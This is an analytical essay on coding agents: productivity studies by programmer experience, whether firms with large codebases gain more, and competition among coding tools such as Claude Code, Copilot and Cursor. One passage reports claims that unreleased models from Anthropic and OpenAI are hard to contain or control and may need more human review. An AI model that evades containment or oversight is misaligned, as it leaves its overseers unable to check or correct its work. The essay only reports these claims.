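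Programmers in the study were 6% more likely to accept the agent's code for each standard deviation of extra experience, according to Plushcap's *cursor the productivity impact of coding agents*. For example, if programmers with average experience accepted 50% of the code, those one standard deviation above average would accept 53%. Experienced programmers also planned more before coding, which may have led the agent to write better code.

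This result doesn't show that experienced programmers gained more, because they may have given the agent easier work, or checked its code faster and accepted it sooner. At Microsoft, longer-serving programmers had accepted a slightly smaller share of autocomplete suggestions than newer staff (24.3% compared with 25.4%), though the difference could be due to chance. It would make sense for experts to accept less from autocomplete but more from agents, because they often already know what to type next, while an agent depends on someone to plan the work.

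Microsoft has since studied tens of thousands of its own engineers as it made two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, widely available between January and April 2026 (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, 2026). Engineers who started using either tool in the first full week of January merged an estimated 24% more pull requests than they would have without it, based on the output of colleagues who used neither. Microsoft's engineers already had older Copilot features, so the estimate measures the gain from adding agents to existing AI tools.

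To see who gained most, the researchers compared each engineer's output in weeks with more and less agent use. Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks without one. Junior engineers and senior managers gained more. Gains were also largest among the newest and the longest-serving staff.

The result for new staff may partly reflect their settling into the job. The researchers left out anyone with less than six months' service, but engineers often keep getting faster after that, with or without an agent. The result for managers may partly reflect their schedules. In a week full of meetings, a manager neither uses the agent nor merges much code, so agent use and merged code rise and fall together even if the agent has no effect. This pattern would be weaker among engineers who code every week.

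Opinions within Microsoft didn't match the measurements for juniors. In a survey after a company event, one respondent called the tools "an especially good fit for experienced, senior developers" and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. Compared with mid-level engineers, juniors were less likely to try Copilot CLI, and senior engineers below management were more likely to. If the juniors who tried it were unusually keen or capable, their gains would overstate what other juniors could expect.

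Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their work. They also note that counting merged pull requests favors small, frequent changes. An engineer who starts splitting each large change into three small ones would appear to have tripled their output.

### Knowledge of the subject

These studies covered only people who already program, so they leave out people like the actuary at the insurance company. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) includes people in other occupations. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

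Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and who tended to correct whom. On this scale, a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

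| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Actions by Claude per prompt | 5 | 12 (experts) |

A session is a verified success if Claude classified it as successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's confirmation. The success rates are adjusted for each session's kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and for the user's broad type of occupation.

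Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a firm may need people with a working knowledge of the subject more than it needs leading specialists. Being a programmer by profession seems to matter less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. But people outside software who choose to use Claude Code are probably more comfortable with computers than most of their colleagues.

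The rating may also exaggerate the value of expertise, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same conversation. If Claude misunderstands a request and the session goes badly, the user's directions may look vague in hindsight. Experts may also be more likely to run tests and commit their code, which would raise their verified success rate even if their results were no better. On the looser measure, which depends less on those habits, novices still failed more often, in 23% of sessions compared with 8–9% for more expert users.

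Anthropic's measure doesn't isolate knowledge of the subject, because its example of an expert request also shows deep knowledge of the codebase. Anthropic also has no data on how the same people would have done without Claude. With the same 30% success rate, an actuary who could never have written a working program may have gained a great deal, while an engineer may have gained very little.

### The pattern across studies

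| Study | Tools | Kind of expertise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | Years of programming | Less experienced people gained more |
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Career stage and years at the company | Juniors and newer staff appeared to gain more, but this could be chance |
| Daniotti and colleagues | Mostly autocomplete and chat | Years on GitHub | Only experienced people gained |
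| Becker and colleagues | Early agents | Knowledge of the task, practice with the tool | Bigger slowdown on familiar tasks, no clear effect of practice |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | Experience | Experienced people accepted more code; gains by experience unknown |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents | Career stage and years at the company | Junior engineers, senior managers, and the newest and longest-serving staff gained more |
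| Anthropic | Claude Code | Knowledge relevant to the task | Novices succeeded less often; gains unknown |

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants. They found that junior programmers tended to benefit more, while results for senior programmers ranged from benefits only they received to a decline in productivity. Programmers mostly had better results when they had practice with a tool, and smaller gains on more complex tasks.

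The review offers less independent support for larger gains among juniors than it seems to. Of the five papers it cites for this tendency, one is Peng and colleagues' experiment and another is METR's first trial, whose participants were all experienced. Only six of the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity discussed programmers' experience as an influence on the results.

Wittig and colleagues also found that the way a study measures productivity affects how favourable its results look. Results were positive in 82% of cases where researchers only described a tendency, but in 54% of cases where they used a statistical test. Programmers' perceptions were also more positive than objective measurements. It is therefore risky to give a survey that favours seniors the same weight as a field experiment that favours juniors.

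My reading of this evidence would be too strong if it ranked novices against experts in general. 

Among professional programmers, juniors probably see a larger percentage rise in completed changes than seniors. Among people who don't program professionally, a basic grasp of the task seems to matter a great deal.

### Why the results differ

A programmer can be an expert at one task and a novice at the next, and studies that give each programmer a single label miss this. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports a survey in which 31% of respondents named speed on their usual tasks as the main value of coding agents, and 30% named work in unfamiliar code, subjects or technologies. A senior engineer who uses an agent to write her first mobile app counts as an expert in Microsoft's data, but she may benefit in the way novices do.

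A larger percentage gain also doesn't always mean more extra value. Suppose a junior programmer's work is worth $100,000 a year to a firm and a senior's is worth $300,000. A 40% gain for the junior adds $40,000, as does a gain of just over 13% for the senior. So even if juniors gain more in percentage terms, a firm with more seniors can get more extra value from the tool.

Counting each person's output separately can hide the extra work it creates for colleagues. Suppose four juniors each submit five changes a week, and a senior engineer spends half an hour reviewing each change, or ten hours in total. If a coding tool raises the juniors' output by 40%, reviewing takes 14 hours, and the senior has four fewer hours for other work. A study would record a large gain for the juniors and a small gain or a loss for the senior, even if the tool helped them all equally with writing code.

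One paper in Wittig and colleagues' review fits this explanation. It found gains for juniors, a decline for experienced programmers and more revisions to pull requests. But at Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests from programmers who had adopted Copilot, so extra output doesn't always mean worse code.

Accepted code may also never become a useful product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* and found that commits increased by 180% but the number of projects increased by only 50%. Sarkar's acceptance figures come from an even earlier stage, before anyone has merged the code. If experienced programmers accept more because they can repair the code later, their acceptance rate will overstate the agent's contribution.

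### How to test each kind of expertise

A decisive trial would vary the four kinds of expertise separately. A large company could recruit new and veteran programmers and give each of them tasks from their own codebase and from another team's, on subjects they know and subjects they don't. It could also give a randomly chosen half of them 100 hours of practice with the agent beforehand, twice the 50 hours over which METR's first trial found no clear benefit from practice. For each task, the company would randomly decide whether the programmer could use AI.

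The researchers would have to choose the tasks, so nobody could hold back the ones where AI helps most. METR is considering fixed tasks, as well as shorter trials with higher pay. Fixed tasks are less realistic than people's own work, but the company could draw them from its real list of bugs and planned features.

METR's first trial gives an idea of how large a trial would need to be. Its confidence interval implies that the logarithm of completion time had a standard deviation of about 0.62 after allowing for the programmers' forecasts. Suppose AI saves novices 20% of their time and experts 10%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability, at the usual significance threshold, would take about 3,400 tasks, 14 times as many as METR had. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, paying the programmers would cost about $1 million. Researchers could use the same tasks to study all four kinds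 of expertise if they balanced the groups, though differences between people would raise the number needed.

Measuring completion time isn't enough, because some novices would never finish without AI. Researchers should set a time limit and have reviewers score the results without knowing who used AI. They should count the reviewers' hours as part of the labor each task took, and check several months later how much repair the code has needed.

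The trial should also last long enough to show whether the gains persist. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that the early gain in those projects had disappeared by the third month. At Microsoft, the gain from agents lasted for all four months of the study. If novices learn from working with an agent, their advantage or disadvantage could also change during the trial, so the researchers should test everyone again without AI at the end.

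## Whether firms with large codebases gain more than other firms

If coding tools help novices most, small firms and newcomers could catch up with established ones. But if the tools work best for experts and improve with training on private code, firms that already have expert programmers and large private codebases could pull ahead. Both arguments depend on the assumption that helping programmers write more code also helps their employers release and sell more software.

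Large firms employ many junior programmers, and a three-person startup may have only senior engineers, which weakens the first chain's further assumption that novices work at small firms. Junior programmers seemed to gain most from AI tools at Microsoft, one of the largest software companies in the world. If experienced programmers gain most instead, as Daniotti and colleagues found in open-source work, a startup with experienced founders could gain more than a bank with a large junior staff.

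It is also uncertain whether private code helps a firm produce more software, because Google's trial of a model trained on its private code didn't show that the company produced more.

### From written code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* tracks the extra code from the programmer's editor to the user. Demirer, Musolff and Yang combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used which tool. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active programmer from exactly a year earlier, because programmers from the same year might have been using AI undetected. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A release is a packaged version of a program with its own version number.

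| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column adds up separate estimates for different groups of programmers. It includes agents that work unattended, except in the bottom row, because those agents can't release software themselves. Without these agents, the rise in commits would be 145%, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

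To check whether commits rose because programmers adopted AI tools during busy periods, Demirer and colleagues looked at two products that don't use AI. Commits showed no lasting rise after programmers subscribed to GitHub Pro, and rose by 23% after they adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if busy periods explained the entire rise with Docker, most of the 109% rise with interactive agents would remain.

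More software is reaching the public, but people don't seem to be using more of it. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. Yet total use of each month's new apps and extensions in their first three months didn't rise in Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

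The extra apps may be worse, or people may not find them among so many others. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and they had barely a year of data on agents, so use may still catch up. They also studied programmers rather than firms, and their data excludes software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, where large private codebases probably matter most.

### Why unlimited code adds little

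To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human work. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimated it at 0.25, meaning that if code became 1% cheaper relative to review, a firm would use only about 0.25% more code for each hour of review. At an elasticity of zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At 1 or above, unlimited code would produce unlimited output, even with a fixed amount of review.

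A simplified version has one stage and gives both inputs equal weight:

Y = (0.5X⁻³ + 0.5H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is output, X is AI-assisted code and H is human review. The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If X and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling X shrinks X⁻³ to one-eighth, so the sum in brackets falls to 0.5625 and output rises by 21%. As X grows without limit, its term approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. Unlimited code therefore adds only 26%, and about four-fifths of that gain comes from the first doubling.

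The same tool can be worth far more to one firm than to another, depending on how much capacity each has to review the code it already writes.

| Review capacity at the start, with code at 1 | Gain from doubling code | Gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 4% |
| 1 | 21% | 26% |
| 2 | 65% | 108% |

In this model, a better coding tool can more than double a firm's output if its reviewers are waiting for code, but it adds almost nothing if the firm already has a long queue of unreviewed changes. Size alone makes no difference, because a firm with ten times as much code and review capacity gets the same percentage gain. Large firms would gain more than small ones only if they had more review capacity relative to their code.

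The equal weights are only for illustration. Demirer and colleagues' best fit gives the previous stage's output a weight of 0.75, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59%. But their model has five stages between a line of code and a release, and each one shrinks the gain, so with those weights unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%. That is close to the 10% they measured for autocomplete, which is expected because they fitted the model to the autocomplete results. Interactive agents exceeded this limit because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

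Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. It holds human work fixed, whereas a real firm could move people from writing code to reviewing it. In the one-stage example, if a firm doubled its code and used the time it saved to do 50% more review, output would rise by 68% instead of 21%. A firm that reorganises quickly could therefore gain more than a firm with better tools and more code.

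### Reviewers, customers and distribution

Established firms employ most of the people who understand their old systems. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Itaú Unibanco, one of Latin America's largest private banks. The bank had planned for four engineers to spend about 18 weeks on a digital-signature service. One engineer with four AI agents finished it in about nine weeks, and the bank estimates that it saved more than 85% of the cost.

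The engineer had more than eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's systems. The most common cause of rework was undocumented behaviour in older software, which the agents broke unless the engineer had described it in advance. Vilas Boas and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the institution and precise specifications limited the project more than the model's ability did. This favours firms with long-serving staff, but mainly for work on their own old systems. A newcomer with no old systems doesn't need that knowledge unless its product has to connect to another organisation's old systems.

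Large firms also require more checks. In one project at a bank, an engineer's hourly output, measured in the bank's own complexity points, rose more than fivefold between the first and last thirds of the project. But each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days from start to delivery, which fits with waiting for approvals, accessibility checks and other teams. A startup may have fewer people to review the work, but it may also need agreement from fewer people.

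This is one project, and the engineer who did the work also took part in the research. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that effort per complexity point fell from 8.93 hours to 2.2, which is a 75% drop, but gives the reduction as 51%.

A newcomer may find it harder to get customers and distribution than to get reviewers. A bank can offer a new feature to millions of existing customers, while a startup has to persuade people to try an unfamiliar product. In *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) studied startups that launched on Product Hunt, a website for presenting new digital products. They grouped the products by how much of their development AI could automate, then compared launches before and after AI coding tools spread.

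First launches increased where AI could do nearly all the work, but website traffic to the extra products fell to zero within a year. The number of economically viable new ventures rose by 11% where AI could do only part of the work, and founders with a scientific or technical education or work history accounted for that entire increase. Cao and Bhatia argue that if AI can build a whole product, competitors can build it too, and customers may make their own.

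These results support the claim that experts gain more from the tools, but not that firms need large codebases to benefit. New ventures have little or no stored code, but those with technical founders did well.

### Adoption, entry and output by firm size

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it in some part of their business, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. The gap remained in August, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*.

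These figures cover all kinds of AI and all kinds of firms, so a five-person software startup counts alongside a five-person hair salon. The difference in adoption could be much smaller among firms that build software. Measuring official adoption also misses some use, because employees sometimes use AI when their firm hasn't adopted it (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

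Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). Fewer than half of the small firms had invested in AI by 2025, but those that invest spend somewhat more per employee than large firms. Small firms mostly pay for subscriptions, while large ones also buy hardware and develop tools for their own needs. This matches the division between renting a general model and training a private one. But the survey doesn't show that the tailored tools work better, and it covers AI in general rather than coding tools.

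Three studies link generative AI to more new firms. Their figures measure different things, so the largest figure doesn't necessarily mean the largest effect.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | US markets with more and less work that AI could do | 6% more startups in the more exposed markets |
| Bena and colleagues | Industries with more and less such work | 20% more startup formation in the more exposed industries |
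| Cai | Chinese areas with more and less AI expertise | Extra entry equal to 6.0% of all new firms nationally |

Cai (2025) and five co-authors used Chinese company registrations up to the end of 2024 and found that small firms accounted for all of the increase in new firms, while fewer large firms entered. This fits the idea that AI lets people start a business with fewer staff. But cheaper programming is only part of the explanation. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2025) found that a growing share of the new startups sold AI products and services, so some probably exist because customers want AI.

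Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, also examined changes within 94,789 US startups founded before ChatGPT. They measured each startup's exposure as the share of its staff's tasks that generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release, more exposed startups made 64% more contributions on GitHub and were 20% more likely to reach the top quarter of sales. Employment fell by 8% in a fully exposed startup relative to one with no exposure. Most startups differ much less in exposure, and a typical difference of ten percentage points would imply a fall of about 0.8%.

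The staff cuts were largest at startups whose founders had coding experience or a computer science background. Most of the cuts were to junior employees, so these startups seem to have used AI to manage with fewer novices rather than to make novices as productive as experts. The GitHub figures cover only the fifth of startups that Gupta and colleagues could match to an account. They also count contributions, an early measure of output that can rise much faster than releases.

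Small firms are therefore entering in greater numbers, and some are producing more with fewer people. None of these studies shows that small firms are taking business from large ones, and none compares firms by how much code they own. Number of employees is a poor proxy for this, because Jane Street has a huge codebase and fairly few programmers, while a supermarket chain with 100,000 employees may own very little software.

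### Models kept for internal use

A firm that trains a model on its own code can keep the model to itself. Google is building coding models for its own programmers and reportedly can't release those trained on its internal code, according to Android Authority's *Skeptical of AI-coded software?* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information. Other software companies can't rent these models, so only Google benefits from them directly.

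However, the same report gives little sign that Google's enormous codebase had put it ahead. In April 2026, engineers at Google DeepMind considered Anthropic's latest coding models better than Google's comparable ones. AI wrote about half of Google's code, compared with nearly all of Anthropic's. The companies reported these shares themselves and may define them differently, and Anthropic's code may also be easier for AI to work with because the company is younger.

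Some of the benefit may also reach outsiders. McNamee writes in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* that Google can use the internal models to help improve the models it releases. A startup that pays to use Gemini could then gain a little from Google's private code without seeing it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a different kind of exclusive model. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies are holding back models far more powerful than any they have released, because they have struggled to make them safe enough. People inside both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back.

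Mills attributes these models' rapid improvement partly to reinforcement learning and doesn't suggest that private code made them stronger. This fits better with the view that computing power and research skill matter most. The companies' advantage over other software firms comes from early access.

| | Private training | Early access |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | A firm with useful records and a model it can train | A model's developer, and anyone it chooses to let in |
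| What it improves | Mainly work on that firm's systems | Potentially any software work |
| What ends it | A public model that does the firm's work equally well | The model's release, or an equally good public model |

When a company has both private code and early access to new models, the two advantages are easy to confuse. Suppose, as in the earlier example of retraining, that private training raises the number of tasks a model completes by 5% and each new general model raises it by 15%. A developer that always uses the next model before its customers get it would stay 15% ahead, even though every model eventually becomes public. If it also trained that model on its own code, it would be about 21% ahead (1.15 × 1.05 = 1.21). An outsider might attribute the whole lead to private code, though most of it came from early access. Google's trial avoided this problem because both groups used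 models from the same generation.

Code written by a stronger internal model still has to go through the same later stages. Mills's sources say the unreleased models are hard to contain or control, so using them safely may take more human review per change, at least until AI can do that review reliably. A developer with a much better model but too few people to check its work would be in the top row of the review table, where unlimited code adds 4%.

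Early access helps a few AI developers, however much code other firms own. An insurer with decades of private code and a startup with none would both have to wait for the same release. Some people Mills spoke to think AI companies could keep their most capable models to themselves and sell products for business, science and mathematics instead. Software firms could then have to compete with the companies that supply their coding tools.

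## Who leads the market for coding tools, and whether data explains it

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies reportedly holding back their strongest models, also make the coding tools that gained the most users in 2026. Few programmers used either tool in early 2025, when GitHub Copilot led the market. GitHub's lead evidently didn't last. There are several possible reasons, and they call for different responses from competition authorities.

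### What programmers use at work

JetBrains, which makes code editors, regularly surveys professional developers around the world about the AI tools they use at work. About 3% used Claude Code in April–June 2025, according to JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* A year later, Claude Code was the most widely used coding tool. The newer figures below are from JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents*, which reports on a survey of more than 15,000 developers.

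| Tool | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| JetBrains' own tools | 11% | 9% |
| OpenCode (open source) | No figure | 7% |
| Antigravity (Google) | 6% | 6% |

Copilot had also been at 29% in 2025, so its whole decline happened in about half a year. The last column adds up to 110% because many developers use several tools, so these figures aren't market shares. But 31% of developers, about four in five of those who use Claude Code, named it as the tool they use most.

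JetBrains sells competing tools, and its editors can also run Claude's agent, Codex and Copilot, so it benefits if customers believe that switching is easy. But a bias towards its own products is unlikely to explain Claude Code's rise, especially since those products lost ground in the same surveys.

Copilot is stronger in large companies. In January, 40% of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used it. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, still calls Copilot the leading coding tool for large enterprises and reports that 65% of them prefer established suppliers where possible. Both accounts could be right, since a bank can keep paying for Copilot licences after half its programmers have moved to Claude Code.

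### Where the money goes

By September 2026 companies were spending $34.0 billion a year on AI coding tools, 7.7 times the roughly $4.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Claude Code and Codex took $24.0 billion of this, or 70%, up from about $1 billion, or 23%, the year before.

Menlo, a venture capital firm, invests in Anthropic (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*), so it gains if people believe Anthropic is winning. It based its estimates on its own market analysis and a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, who oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending. That is only a little over 2% of the $177 billion that Menlo thinks companies spend on using AI.

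It's also unclear where Menlo counts Copilot. Claude Code and Codex account for $24.0 billion of the market. Rojas attributes the remaining $10.1 billion to independent companies, led by Cursor, Cognition and Factory, and to app builders such as Lovable, so Copilot must either be included in that $10.1 billion or be missing from the total.

Menlo attributes 96% of coding spending to "AI-native" companies. If it counts GitHub's owner, Microsoft, among the established companies that share the other 4%, Copilot accounts for at most about $1.4 billion. Otherwise, Menlo left Copilot out or put it in another category, such as office assistants, and the leaders' 70% share is too high.

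### How concentrated the market is

The Herfindahl index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market with a hundred firms of equal size scores 100. Under US merger guidelines, a market with a score above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Two firms with 70% between them score at least 35² + 35² = 2,450, because an even split gives the smallest sum of squares. If Claude Code alone has more than half the market, as Rojas reports, the minimum is 50² + 20² = 2,900. The remaining firms would add almost nothing if they were all tiny, and at most 900 if one firm had the whole 30%.

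Leaving out Copilot probably wouldn't change the conclusion. Two firms with a combined 60% of a market score at least 1,800 (30² + 30²). The leaders' share would fall from 70% to 60% only if Menlo had missed $6.0 billion of spending on other tools.

A market can stay concentrated while its leader changes. If we count each use of a listed tool in JetBrains' surveys as one unit, so that a developer with three tools counts three times, the concentration index is about 2,290 for January 2026 and 2,090 for the middle of the year. Concentration fell slightly between the two surveys, even though Claude Code went from being used much less than Copilot to being used nearly twice as much. The small fall may mean nothing, because the surveys list slightly different tools, but the market clearly didn't gradually concentrate around an established leader.

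The market looks far more lopsided in public code. In December 2026, Claude Code accounted for 83% of the 225.8 million commits and pull requests in Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), up from 77% in the August edition. The index covers only public GitHub work that Amplifying can trace to a particular agent. It also counts Codex's work in pull requests, each of which can contain many commits, so it understates Codex's share.

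### GitHub's lost lead

GitHub hosted more code than any other company, and its Copilot brought AI-assisted coding to wide attention in 2023. It therefore had both private code and usage data years before Anthropic had a coding tool. Anthropic, a newcomer with 3% of developers, still overtook it within about a year, which suggests that having this data isn't enough to keep the lead.

People who think data gives an advantage can reply that GitHub used little of the data it had. It excludes business customers' sessions from training, and it started training on individual subscribers' sessions only in April 2026.

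This is a good reply, but it narrows the claimed advantage to companies that have permission to train on their data and the skill to benefit from it. GitHub's change of policy will provide a better test. If training on individuals' sessions makes Copilot noticeably better for business customers, then GitHub already had valuable data that it wasn't using.

### Google's coding team

Google trained a model on its private records, and in September 2025 the tuned model beat ordinary Gemini in everyday use. Seven months later, Google DeepMind formed a team to improve Gemini's coding ability, partly because its researchers thought Anthropic's tools were better.

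The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* reports that Sebastian Borgeaud, who previously ran pretraining for DeepMind's models, led the team. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved. Brin wrote in a memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". He required every engineer working on Gemini to use internal agents for complex tasks, and Google ranked teams by how much they used its internal coding tool, Jetski.

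The team concentrated on long tasks, such as writing software from scratch, in which a model has to read files and work out what the user wants. Google's records probably help less with such tasks than their size suggests, because they mostly show people changing an enormous existing system and using libraries that nobody outside Google has.

Google was also weak with customers. The share of developers using Antigravity, the code editor it launched in November 2025, stayed at 6% while the share who had heard of it rose from 29% to 47%. Menlo estimates that Google's share of company spending on access to language models for all purposes fell from 21% to 9% in a year.

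However, Google's sales are poor evidence about how much training models on its internal code helps its own programmers, because outside customers never used those models. Those sales are better evidence against the idea that a company with a huge private codebase will also end up selling the best coding tool.

The two cases are evidence against the idea that merely owning data gives a company a lead. They are little evidence about Anthropic's current position, because Claude Code has more users than Copilot had at 29%, and Anthropic trains on individual users' coding sessions unless they opt out. If usage data does give a compounding advantage, it may have started to do so only recently, for Anthropic.

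### Better models

Menlo argues that "money follows capability", and the order of events mostly supports this. Rojas notes that Anthropic's models had ranked at or near the top of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark since 2024. Data from Claude Code's users can't have created that lead, because the tool didn't exist when the lead began.

Menlo treats the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 as the turning point for agents. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, traffic from agents tripled the following week. It overtook human traffic in February 2026, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude Code's share of developers rose by about 6 percentage points between September and January, then by another 21 points by the middle of the year.

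Codex is a less clear case. OpenAI launched a desktop version and promoted it in ChatGPT, which 28% of developers already used for coding at work. The share of developers who had heard of Codex rose from 27% to 65% in half a year. Some of its growth must be due to this promotion, though the example of Antigravity suggests that publicity alone isn't enough.

Model quality also can't fully explain why Claude Code overtook Cursor, because Cursor's customers could use Claude too. Anthropic may have built better software around the model. It may also have had an advantage on price, since Cursor has to pay Anthropic whenever a customer uses Claude, while Anthropic can set any price for its own tool.

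A better model may itself be the result of better data, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much this explains the quality of its current models. But Anthropic didn't have a popular coding agent in 2024, so the data that helped its models then must have been data a company could get without one.

### Price

Cheap models are gaining a larger share of usage but not of spending. Open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for proprietary ones, according to 岳 (2026), *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news report on Menlo's findings. Over the year, open-weight models' share of the tokens US companies used rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%.

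These figures are consistent with each other. At those prices, models that process 19% of the tokens would receive

(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

of the money. Shares of spending therefore exaggerate how much of the work the leaders do. The figures cover all business uses of AI, and the gap could be smaller in coding, where a failed task can cost a programmer an hour. If price were the main reason for choosing a tool, though, the most expensive models wouldn't be taking a growing share of the money.

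### Computing power

IDC (2026), a market research company, calls the supply of graphics processors the main limit on developing leading models. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, similarly predicts that leadership in AI will depend on how quickly companies can add computing power. This view is unsurprising because SpaceX sells computing power.

SpaceX's experience is evidence that computing power isn't enough. Capital expenditure at its AI division, xAI, was $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Yet PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) describes xAI as significantly behind the leading developers, and says that neither its computing power nor its exclusive data from the social network X had been enough for it to catch up. Google had a similar problem despite having both computing power and private code.

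A company can also lead without owning the computers it uses. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing capacity, according to Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026). That's $15 billion a year, which very few companies could afford. Computing power probably better explains why the leaders are a small group of rich companies than which of them is ahead.

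### Switching costs

Rojas attributes Claude Code's lead partly to switching costs, which are what a customer loses by changing suppliers, such as the time spent retraining staff. Once a team has built its tests and review process around one model, its managers would rather renew the contract than start again. JetBrains takes the opposite view, that programmers will always move to the better tool.

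The surveys mostly support JetBrains. Copilot lost more than a quarter of its share of developers in about six months, and Cursor lost a third. In China, Cursor's share fell from 28% to 16%. High switching costs should have slowed these losses and helped Copilot, the established tool, against Claude Code. They may have helped it in large companies, where Copilot held on longer.

However, switching costs only protect money that customers are already spending. The market grew 7.7-fold in a year, so the previous year's spending was only 13% of the new total. The other 87% was open to any supplier, even if no existing customer was willing to switch. Independent toolmakers' sales nearly tripled over the same year, but their share of the market fell from about three-quarters to 30%.

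Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. If it rose by only 20% next year, existing spending would make up 83% of the total, and the habits Rojas describes could matter much more. Claude Code would then benefit from switching costs, even though they did little to help it win.

### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX bought Cursor partly for its data, in the largest purchase of a coding toolmaker in 2026. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that Cursor's place in programmers' daily work "generates valuable developer interaction data", according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion*. SpaceX also wanted to own everything from computing infrastructure to models and applications.

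Cursor had plenty of users but wanted computing power. *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Cursor said the deal would give it "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". SpaceX already had plenty of computing power and paid for users and their data, so neither company seems to have thought that its own asset was enough.

It's unclear how much computing power Cursor will get. SpaceX has deals to supply computing capacity to Anthropic and Google worth a combined $2.15 billion a month (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It now earns money from Claude Code's growth by renting out processors that Cursor could use to compete with Claude Code.

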